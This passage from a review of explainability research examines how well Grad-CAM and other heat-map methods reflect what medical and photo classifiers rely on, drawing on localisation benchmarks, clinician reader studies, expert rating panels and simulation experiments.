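The maps did worst on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes. For lung lesions, such as nodules, IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' and the hit rate was 65.9% below. A network can be accurate even when its maps miss the finding, as happened with support devices. The network ranked an X-ray with a device above one without about 97% of the time, but the map's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The maps' coarse grid may be part of the reason, since a wire or tube is much thinner than one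 grid cell.

For two findings, the maps had a higher IoU than the radiologists, but they had no significant advantage in hit rate for either. The difference in IoU for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, was 128.1%. This does not establish that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a radiologist. Consolidation often has no sharp edge, so the two groups of radiologists may have drawn quite different boundaries, and a large highlighted area can overlap a large outline simply because both are large.

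In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found a similar gap with newly trained networks. They used 520 findings that the radiologists in the earlier benchmark had also located. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches. The radiologists scored 88.8%. Because the outlines came from the same benchmark, the study confirms the gap for other networks but not for other radiologists.

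### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

These scores measure the network and the heat-map method together. Saporta and colleagues point out that a sound network with a bad map, a bad network with a faithful map, and a bad network with a bad map would all score poorly. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases.

A heat map can score poorly against a radiologist's outline because it correctly shows that a network relies on spurious cues. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues, who found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on side markers, annotations and the borders of the X-ray. A faithful heat map of such a network would highlight a side marker in the corner, so its IoU with an outline of diseased lung would be zero.

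An unfaithful map can score well, as the edge detector would on handwritten digits. The heart is in roughly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a map that always highlighted that area would score a hit for nearly every enlarged heart, regardless of the network. Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 96.4% for enlarged hearts at one hospital, but that number alone is weak evidence that the maps were faithful.

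A heat map can also match the radiologist's outline when the network is relying on the wrong feature. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors have inserted to treat it. The drain may well lie inside the outline, so a viewer would see the heat there and conclude that the network had recognised the collapse. But the network would miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

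A heat map can differ from the radiologist's outline even when the network is sound and the map accurately shows what it relied on. For example, a radiologist outlines the whole heart, but a network could estimate the heart's size from its left and right edges alone. An accurate map would then highlight only those edges and have a low IoU with the outline.

Changing the image shows more directly what a model relies on. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They swapped in another patient's X-ray, or blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked, and recorded whether the answer changed. One medical system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question regardless of which X-ray it received. A heat map for one of those answers would still have a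 hottest pixel, and the map would score a hit if that pixel happened to fall on the disease.

### Whether misplaced heat is a useful warning

A defender of heat maps can accept all of this and reply that clinicians don't need to know whether the network or the map is at fault. If the network predicts pneumonia but the map highlights the patient's shoulder, clinicians have a reason to be careful either way.

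Misplaced heat is a useful warning of error only if it is more common when the network is wrong than when it is right. The finding must also have a definite location and be large enough for a coarse map to mark, and the clinician must be able to judge the highlighted spot independently. Otherwise the warning will often be false. Chapagai and colleagues found that when DenseNet-121 correctly reported a finding at Stanford, the hottest pixel missed the outline about 31% of the time. A clinician who rejected every report with misplaced heat would have discarded nearly a third of the correct ones.

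Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether heat maps reveal errors. They trained their networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive reports were false alarms, so there were many errors that the maps could have revealed.

For each map, they computed what they call anatomical enrichment by dividing the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest takes up half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, about the typical value for DenseNet-121. The table gives the probability that a correct positive report scores higher than a false alarm, separately for enrichment and for the network's confidence. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the cut-off for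 reporting a finding. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score used to detect false alarms (DenseNet-121) | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Heat maps were not useful for detecting errors at the first two sites. They did better in Hanoi, but much of that difference came from the mix of findings, and the value for a typical single finding was only 0.53. Chapagai and colleagues also combined enrichment with measures of confidence, with weights set on NIH data. Adding enrichment never improved error detection by more than 0.011 on the same scale. In Hanoi it made detection worse for DenseNet-121, because concentrated heat was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

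The maps changed when the researchers randomised the networks' final layers, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. Chapagai and colleagues have a more basic explanation for DenseNet-121's poor results. The network computes its score by averaging each feature map, weighting the averages and adding them up. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map contains the same numbers that make up the score, arranged by position, much like the evidence map for diabetic retinopathy, so it cannot provide independent evidence about whether the score is right.

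However, enrichment only roughly approximates a clinician's judgement. Heat on the healthy lung counts as well placed because it is inside the chest, but a radiologist who saw normal tissue there might reject the report. The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether clinicians can learn more from a map than enrichment measures.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan had already put a similar question to clinicians in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received nine short case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive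 pulmonary disease were as causes.

The first two vignettes had no AI input and established a baseline. The next six came with the model's ratings for the three diagnoses, and the ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw a heat map with each AI rating and 231 did not. Miliard writes in *JAMA research* that three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and the other three a systematically biased one.

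*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice, because the heat was entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

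Accuracy in the baseline vignettes was 73%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed.

| Model | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.2 points less with the biased model than those who didn't, and gained 1.5 points more with the sound model. If clinicians had used the maps to recognise bias, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model, but the two benefits differ by only 0.7 points. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the maps did not mitigate the harm. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient did not have.

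One possible reason is that a heat map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs cannot tell from it that the model is responding to bone density, or that it is using bone density to estimate age. To reject the model's rating, the clinician has to work this out, or at least decide that ribs are irrelevant to pneumonia, with the rating in front of them.

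*Grad-CAM* had reported a more encouraging result in 2016, when its maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But those users could compare two networks, whereas a clinician usually has only one and no example of what a better map would look like.

Random assignment and the large sample make this study much stronger evidence than the study of optometrists at Moorfields. However, the clinicians answered a web survey instead of treating patients, and they were younger than average. They decide on treatment but don't specialize in reading images, so radiologists might have done better. Each participant saw only three cases from a biased model, which left little opportunity to notice a pattern, such as highlighted bones in one elderly patient after another. Clinicians who used the model every day in a hospital would have more opportunities, but probably less time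 to look at each map.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of heat maps have mostly been smaller, and their results vary. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the most favourable results. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The maps were also much better than those for chest X-rays, scoring 91% on the Pointing Game.

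Good maps may well have led readers to tumours they had missed. But every radiologist had already seen every image once, which could account for some of the gain in speed and accuracy. The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw the model's prediction without the heat map, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the map.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The pattern is the same as for diabetic retinopathy.

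When a study has only three readers, replacing one of them could change its conclusion. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) followed three radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI display. When the AI raised a false alarm, two of them adopted it in 8.3% of cases and the third in 66.7%.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, come closer to addressing the question of faulty models. They showed chest X-rays to 33 physicians and medical students, only about one in eight of whom specialised in radiology. Each format of explanation was tested with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across the formats, 50% of participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other format, and participants rated them as harder to understand than no explanation.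 With only two cases per format, though, heat maps could have ranked last because of one unusually difficult X-ray.

None of these studies combines random assignment with a deliberately biased model, so they do little to change the conclusion from the vignette experiment. They also don't show whether radiologists would spot a fault that hospital physicians missed, which is the largest gap in that experiment. Radiologists seem to value the maps. Those interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named the heat map and the confidence level as the most essential information, and one said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". But as with the optometrists at Moorfields, greater trust does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses.

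## Small panels of medical experts rating maps

An experiment with hundreds of clinicians is expensive, so developers often ask two or three specialists to rate a model's maps instead. The specialists typically use a five-point scale or mark each map as relevant or not relevant. They give only their opinion of the maps, whereas a reader study measures whether clinicians diagnose patients better with them.

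### Two radiologists and coronary plaque

In *Clinically Validated XAI for Calcified Plaque Segmentation in Coronary CT Angiography*, Siaulys, Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline calcified plaque, the calcium deposits in the walls of the heart's arteries. The deposits are often small, and CT scans make them look larger than they are, so even specialists draw their edges differently.

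The researchers compared a version of the model that started from ResNet101, a network trained on labelled photographs, with one that started from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. On a test set of five patients, the two versions drew almost equally good outlines, with median Dice scores of 0.710 for ResNet101 and 0.732 for DINOv2. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. The Grad-CAM heat maps differed much more. With ResNet101, 43% of the heat fell on plaque and 64% inside the arteries, compared with 68% and 91% with DINOv2.

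Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in heart imaging, then reviewed the models' outlines and heat maps for cases in which they had just outlined the plaques themselves. They judged whether the outlines and maps were anatomically plausible and clinically relevant, and in particular whether the heat lay on calcium and stayed inside the arteries. They worked independently at first, then settled their differences by discussion.

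The two radiologists found that DINOv2 more consistently produced coherent maps with little stray heat. Siaulys and colleagues write in their abstract that the improvement was "qualitatively confirmed by expert radiologists", and their title describes the explanations as clinically validated. But they report no rating scale, no scores and no number of maps, so the radiologists might have preferred DINOv2 in nearly every case or in slightly more than half. The median Dice score of 0.82 that they report measures agreement between the radiologists' outlines of the plaque, not between their opinions of the maps. They are more cautious in the discussion section than in the title, and treat the clinical validity of such explanations as an open question.

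The design of the models also makes the radiologists' approval less informative. Both versions received a mask of the arteries along with the scan, and their training penalised any plaque predicted outside it:

loss = outline error + 0.1 × average over pixels of (1 − V) · P

Here V is 1 inside an artery and 0 outside, and P is the predicted probability of plaque. Both versions used the same mask and penalty, so these alone do not explain why DINOv2's heat was better confined. The researchers had given both models the locations of the arteries and trained them to stay within them, so heat inside the arteries is weak evidence of what either model learned from the scan.

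The researchers tried Grad-CAM on several layers and chose the final one, partly because its maps best matched the outlined plaque. A heat map from a layer so close to the output probably shows little more than the predicted outline in colour. If so, the radiologists who approved the map were largely approving the outline a second time.

### Scores for lung and knee maps

*LungCraft* (Kodipyaka, Suganya and Johnson, 2026) uses a five-point scale. Its system classifies lung tumours on CT scans as benign or malignant. It explains each result with a Grad-CAM map and SHAP, a method that estimates how much each measured feature, such as uneven texture, contributed to the prediction.

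Two reviewers with experience in medical imaging scored this system and six published ones on five criteria:

- whether the system locates the tumour as a radiologist would expect
- whether it indicates which features influenced the decision
- whether the format suits clinicians
- whether explanations are stable across similar cases
- whether the highlighted regions and features match recognised signs of disease.

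The "Interpretability Index" is the average of all the scores. *LungCraft* scored 4.6, three systems with other explanations scored 4.0 to 4.2, and three with no explanation scored 3.5 to 3.9. The reviewers' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79.

The three systems with no explanation all scored higher than the scoring rules allow. Such a system automatically received 1 point for indicating features and 1 for format, so even with full marks on the other three criteria it could score no more than (1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5, or 3.4. The reviewers also rated the published systems from the descriptions and pictures in the papers, and Kodipyaka and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are only indicative. The index therefore can't support a claim that one system's explanations are better than another's.

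Raza, Abbas and Hanif (2026) ran a larger review in *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*. Their model grades knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). They tested Grad-CAM maps and attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to each of 49 squares.

Two musculoskeletal radiologists reviewed maps for 150 test images, 30 from each grade. They independently judged whether each map's highlighted region overlapped the joint, whether the explanation was anatomically plausible, and whether it was relevant to the assigned grade. They discussed disagreements, and a senior radiologist decided any that remained. In the final ratings, 82.7% of Grad-CAM maps and 78.0% of attention maps were clinically relevant.

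One sentence in the results, which says that without an expert review "these results must remain unfilled", reads like an instruction left over from a template. This raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked these figures, though it does not prove that they are wrong.

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

A panel's ratings mean little if another specialist would have given quite different ones, so researchers report how often the raters agree. But two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the maps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer:

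κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *LungCraft* includes a small example. Two reviewers marked the Grad-CAM maps of six cases as clinically relevant or not, with these results:

| | Reviewer 2: relevant | Reviewer 2: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: relevant | 5 | 1 | 6 |
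| Reviewer 1: not relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The reviewers agreed on five of the six maps, or 83.3%. To find the expected agreement, multiply the two reviewers' rates for each answer and add the results:

expected agreement = (6/6 × 5/6) + (0/6 × 1/6) = 5/6

The expected agreement equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Because Reviewer 1 approved every map, kappa would have been 0 whichever map Reviewer 2 had rejected.

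Kodipyaka and colleagues instead report a kappa of 0.45, which they call moderate agreement. They give the expected agreement as 0.694, which is 5/6 × 5/6, so they may have assumed that both reviewers approved five of the six maps. They rightly warn that kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates and that six cases are too few for clinical validation.

To support the ratings, they also report an overlap score, the share of the expert's tumour outline that the highlighted region covers. Across the six cases, it averaged 83.5% when they kept all pixels above a cut-off of 0.5, and 71.2% with a cut-off of 0.3. This drop is impossible under their definition, because lowering the cut-off only adds pixels to the highlighted region.

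With a kappa of 0, these ratings provide no evidence that the reviewers could tell good maps from bad ones in the same way. The reviewers may still have agreed perfectly about what makes a good map and hesitated over one difficult case.

Two panels with the same rate of agreement can have very different kappas. In one invented panel, two raters each judge 100 maps. Both approve 90, and each rejects a different five of the other ten, so they never reject the same map. They agree on 90% of the maps, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. In a second invented panel, both raters approve 45 maps, both reject 45, and each alone rejects five of the last ten, so they mostly agree on which maps are bad. They also agree on 90% of the maps, but the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, so kappa is 0.8.

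The knee study is closer to the second panel. Kappa was 0.76 for the Grad-CAM maps and 0.70 for the attention maps. If the 0.76 refers to clinical relevance and each radiologist approved about 83% of the maps, the agreement expected by chance would be about 71%, and the two would have disagreed on only about ten of the 150 maps. This is good agreement, but it shows only that the radiologists had similar standards. They could share a mistaken idea of how the model works.

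### What discussion conceals

Specialists can sensibly settle a diagnosis by discussion, since one may notice what another has missed. But when they are testing explanations, their disagreement is part of the result. If two experienced radiologists can't agree on whether a map makes sense, clinicians who see it in their work will probably disagree too.

Suppose one radiologist approves 18 of 20 maps and another approves 10. After discussion, they agree on 17, and the researcher reports that 85% of the maps were clinically relevant. Readers would not learn that one of the two radiologists had at first approved only half of the maps. They also couldn't tell whether that radiologist changed their mind because of a good argument, a colleague's seniority or the wish to finish. In the eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, joint answers could have hidden the behavior of the one radiologist who adopted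 most of the AI's false alarms.

Discussion can also make a map seem better than it is. A radiologist may see nothing of interest in the highlighted area until a colleague suggests what the model might have detected there, such as a faint irregularity at the edge of the bone. Neither of them knows whether the model used that irregularity. The suggestion may be good radiology, but it comes from the colleague rather than the map, and a clinician working alone would have only the map.

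Raza and colleagues report kappa alongside the final percentages, so readers can estimate how much the discussion changed the results, whereas the plaque study gives only the radiologists' joint conclusion.

### Experts reward what they expect

A more basic weakness of ratings is that they measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and better agreement would not change this. Specialists in these studies are asked whether heat lies on calcium, whether it overlaps the joint, or whether it matches what a radiologist would expect. Such questions encourage them to compare each map with their own idea of where the evidence should be. The radiologists in the plaque study had even drawn their own answers shortly before they saw the maps.

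A map that ignores the model can do well on such questions, as the edge detector's outlines of digits did. Calcium is very bright on CT, so a simple routine that coloured the brightest spots in each artery would mostly colour plaque. In the knee X-rays, the joint lies near the centre, and Raza and colleagues relied on this when they cropped each image to a fixed central rectangle to display the joint. A coloured patch at the centre of every image would therefore overlap the joint in nearly all of them.

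Most of the knee model's errors were between neighbouring grades. A map that highlights the joint looks equally reasonable for grade 2 and grade 3, so it can't show why the model chose one over the other. The paper also does not report whether radiologists rated maps differently when the model was wrong. Given the model's accuracy on each grade, a typical sample of 150 images would contain only about 11 errors, too few for a reliable comparison.

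Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, provide some direct evidence of what specialists rate highly. They adapted a model that generates X-rays from text so that it could also interpret existing X-rays. Given an X-ray and a phrase from a radiology report, such as one describing pneumonia in the left lung, the adapted model produces a heat map showing where the phrase applies.

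To improve these maps, the researchers worked out where each anatomical region usually appears and trained the model to concentrate the map's heat there whenever a phrase named that region. They changed only how the model represents words for locations. The average intersection over union with the reference boxes rose from 22.0% to 29.5% on the main benchmark.

In a pilot study with two radiologists, ratings correlated significantly with this overlap and with the contrast between heat inside and outside the box. The result is reassuring for this task, because the map is meant to show where a finding is and a radiologist is the right person to judge that. Vilouras and colleagues also found that more accurate maps were associated with better detection of collapsed lungs.

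The same correlation would be a problem for a map meant to explain a diagnosis. A developer could raise the ratings by training the system to highlight the expected area, even if the diagnosis still depended on something else.

Experts can also be wrong about what a scan shows. When Siaulys and colleagues reviewed the plaque model's false positives, they found that two of the eight in the validation set were plausible plaques that the annotators had missed. A reviewer comparing the heatmap with the original outlines would have judged the heat on these spots to be misplaced.

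### A panel that could reject a bad explanation

A panel's ratings are useful evidence only if the panel would rate a bad explanation poorly. The table shows to what extent the three reviews of explanation maps had features that make this more likely. For lung cancer, it covers the review of six maps.

| Feature | Plaque | Lung | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | No | Not reported | Not reported; one question refers to the grade |
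| Method hidden | Not reported | No standard blinding | Not reported |
| Control maps from an untrained model | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Planted errors | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Independent ratings first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement about the maps published | No | Yes, with a faulty kappa | Yes |

Suppose a researcher repeats the knee study with all of these features. To limit confirmation bias, the radiologists first see each X-ray and its map without the model's grade, and describe what the highlighted area shows and which grade it suggests. The X-ray alone also suggests a grade, so another group should answer without any map for comparison. Hiding the prediction would be much harder in the plaque study because a heat map from the last layer nearly reveals the predicted outline.

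The researcher also hides which method or model produced each map. A radiologist who has seen a few Grad-CAM maps will recognise their smooth blobs even without the name, so all the maps need the same colours, resolution and smoothing, and they should appear in random order. Hiding the source matters most when the developers hope the panel will prefer their new model.

Some of the maps are controls. The researcher makes them from a network with random weights, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and mixes them with the real maps. A fixed patch over the centre of the knee would be another useful control. If radiologists call 83% of the real maps relevant but also approve 75% of the controls, most of their approval doesn't depend on what the model learned. If they approve only 10% of the controls, the real maps contain something that maps from an untrained model lack. Controls also give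 the raters maps they should reject, and kappa is hard to interpret without such maps.

A map can do better than one from an untrained model and still be unfaithful. Planted errors test faithfulness more directly. The researcher adds a small white square to the corner of every image of a knee graded severe in a second training set, then trains another model on that set. To confirm that this model relies on the square, the researcher removes it from some test images and checks that the predicted grade changes.

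The radiologists then see maps from both models and say what each model seems to be using. The researcher knows the answer for the second model, so can mark their responses for that model right or wrong. The researcher can also collect the usual five-point ratings. If the radiologists give high ratings to maps that highlight the joint and don't show the model's reliance on the square, the scale favors plausible maps over faithful ones.

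Each radiologist submits all their ratings before any discussion. The researcher publishes the ratings separately for real maps, controls and planted errors, and for correct and incorrect predictions. Two raters are too few to tell an unusual specialist from a typical one, so a sample-size calculation should set the number of raters as well as the number of maps. The panel can discuss difficult cases afterwards if the researcher reports both the original and revised ratings.

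## Guessing an image classifier's prediction from its explanation

When people guess a model's prediction instead of rating its explanation, the researcher can mark their answers right or wrong. These experiments mostly use photographs of animals and everyday objects, so hundreds of lay people can take part online. The main difficulty is that people can often see what is in these photographs without any explanation.

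### Four kinds of explanation in one experiment

In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton University used *HIVE* to compare four methods whose explanations look very different. Two of these were Grad-CAM and BagNet. Rather like the model for diabetic retinopathy, BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the photograph. It makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total.

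The other two methods use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. For each prototype, it finds the most similar part of a new photograph and scores the similarity. It then predicts the species with the highest weighted total. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether one prototype appears in the photograph, and the result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species.

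In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. Random answers would be right 50% of the time. In the distinction task, they saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so chance was 25%. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also had to say which of the four classes the network had predicted, a multiple-choice form of forward simulation.

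Participants might see four heat maps of the same bird, each for a different species of sparrow, but they did not see the species' names. They also did not know the bird's true species or which option the network had chosen.

The prototype methods' explanations had to be simplified for participants. A full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, and a list of scores and weights. Participants mainly saw prototypes matched with regions of the photograph being classified, and rated how similar each pair looked. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 decision points, so in the distinction task participants saw the network's choices up to the last two steps, then made those two choices themselves to arrive at one of four species.

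Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in total. They tested all four methods on bird images and also tested the two heat-map methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 mostly everyday categories.

### Most people believed the wrong predictions

The table gives the share of predictions that participants in the agreement task judged to be correct.

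| Method and pictures | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The gap between the two columns is more informative because it shows how much the explanations helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The gap was almost 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, about 5 for Grad-CAM on birds, and less than 2 for BagNet on ImageNet.

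Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias. But the experiment can't show that the explanations caused it, because no group judged predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. A placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the prediction, would have solved this problem. If people had also believed 60% of predictions shown with a heat map from some other photograph, the cause would have been a general readiness to say yes.

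### Choosing among four explanations

People did better in the distinction task when the network was right. On birds, they chose the correct class 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. But when the network is right, the correct class and the predicted class are the same, so it is unclear from these scores whether people had identified the network's prediction or the bird's actual class.

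With Grad-CAM maps, participants identified the network's prediction for 53.6% of the photographs it misclassified, more than twice the rate expected by chance, but they identified the true species for only 26.4%. The maps therefore gave people some idea of which species the network had predicted but almost no help in noticing that it was wrong. Participants may have been able to identify the prediction because the map for the predicted species tended to cover the bird most neatly. If so, they could have picked it out without learning anything about why the network predicted that species.

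BagNet is an extreme case of leakage because it always predicts the class whose map has the most heat. A participant could get a perfect score just by picking the reddest of four maps. Even so, participants found the predicted species only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading candidates look much alike to people.

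ProtoTree did badly for another reason. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06), and a step such as "this wing resembles that wing" doesn't explain much to a viewer who can't see the resemblance. Participants understood decision trees well enough, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly.

Participants rated their own understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good". The rating fell slightly after they learned their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

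### Removing the explanation before the test

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, deal with leakage by removing the explanation before people guess. Participants first study five photographs, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and try to work out what the model bases its predictions on. They then predict its output for seven new photographs without explanations, although they can look back at the earlier examples. An explanation that merely gave away the prediction for its own photograph would not help them with the new ones. Participants do this three times, seeing 15 examples in total.

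The score compares these people with others who studied the same examples without explanations:

Utility(K) = accuracy after K examples with explanations / accuracy after K examples without explanations

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's output. Suppose that after five examples, people without explanations predict the model's output correctly 50% of the time and people with explanations 60%. The utility is 60/50, or 1.2. After ten examples the two groups reach 60% and 78%, which gives 1.3, and after 15 they reach 64% and 80%, which gives 1.25. Colin and colleagues combine the three values by taking the area under their curve. Their published scores match the ordinary average, which would be 1.25 here. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means people did better without them.

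The researchers collected data from 1,150 online workers, and the main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening. They used three models, each with a different pair of classes. The first distinguished huskies from wolves and had learned from biased training photographs to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which are so similar in shape that people have to look at details such as the veins. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

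One group in each experiment saw a placebo map, which marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the model. An asterisk in the table marks scores significantly better than those without an explanation.

| Method | How it makes the map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Marks whatever stands out in the photograph | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | Computes how a small change in each pixel would change the score | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
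| Gradient × input | Multiplies that value by the pixel's brightness | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up such values as the photograph fades in from a blank one | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages saliency maps of noisy copies | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and records the fall in the score | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the network's last feature maps | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

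Explanations helped people discover that the first model relied on the background. Some also helped with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each score is divided by the accuracy of people without explanations, and the maximum score is lower when that accuracy is high. On the leaves, the group without explanations averaged about 75%, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33.

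Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image affected the prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. A viewer can guess the rule when the map highlights the snow behind a husky, but when it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model used their shape, size or colour. Clinicians had the same problem with maps that highlighted a patient's ribs.

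To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps were less useful the more similar these regions looked. The idea is convincing, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

The design also lets researchers compare methods without simplifying their explanations. Colin and colleagues object to the simplified explanations in the distinction task because complexity can make an explanation useless. But an explanation scores well on their own test only if it teaches a general rule. A map that correctly explained one odd prediction might be valuable to the person affected by that prediction and still score 1.

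### When people can recognise the object themselves

The main objection to all these tests is that participants may guess correctly just by recognising what is in the image. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly and a participant recognises every object in them. The participant can ignore the explanation, name what they see, and still predict the classifier's output 90% of the time.

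*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), a study at TUD Dresden University of Technology, shows how little of a picture people need to recognize a scene. The researchers blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. In some versions, Grad-CAM or another heat-map method called XRAI chose that 5%. In others, it came from people's eye movements or from outlines they had drawn around the relevant area. Participants read a word, such as "office", and then decided whether the visible part belonged to that kind of scene.

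Two experiments with 24 people each gave similar results. In the second, which was harder because the wrong word always named a similar kind of scene, people made errors on only 6.0% of Grad-CAM's regions from indoor scenes. When given the same regions, the network that Grad-CAM was explaining never had the correct class among its top five predictions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which had to choose among 365 classes and had not learned to handle large black areas. But it shows that people can succeed by using knowledge the network lacks. For example, someone can recognise a dining room from a few plates, regardless of why the network classified it as one.

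The study's methods can be compared because every version left the same amount of the picture visible. Neither method was better overall. For pictures of lighthouses and windmills, people made errors on 15.0% of Grad-CAM's regions and 7.5% of XRAI's. For indoor scenes, XRAI was much worse, at 16.2%. The Dresden researchers say they cannot tell whether the maps are useful, because they had no condition without explanations. Randomly chosen regions of the same size would have been a helpful control, because people might recognise many of those too.

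Whether participants' ability to recognize the object is a problem depends on the research question. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) separates tasks about the image from tasks about what the AI is doing, and warns that their results can differ. If the task is to decide whether a photograph shows a lorikeet, people should use everything they know about lorikeets, and the researcher needs to find out what the explanation adds.

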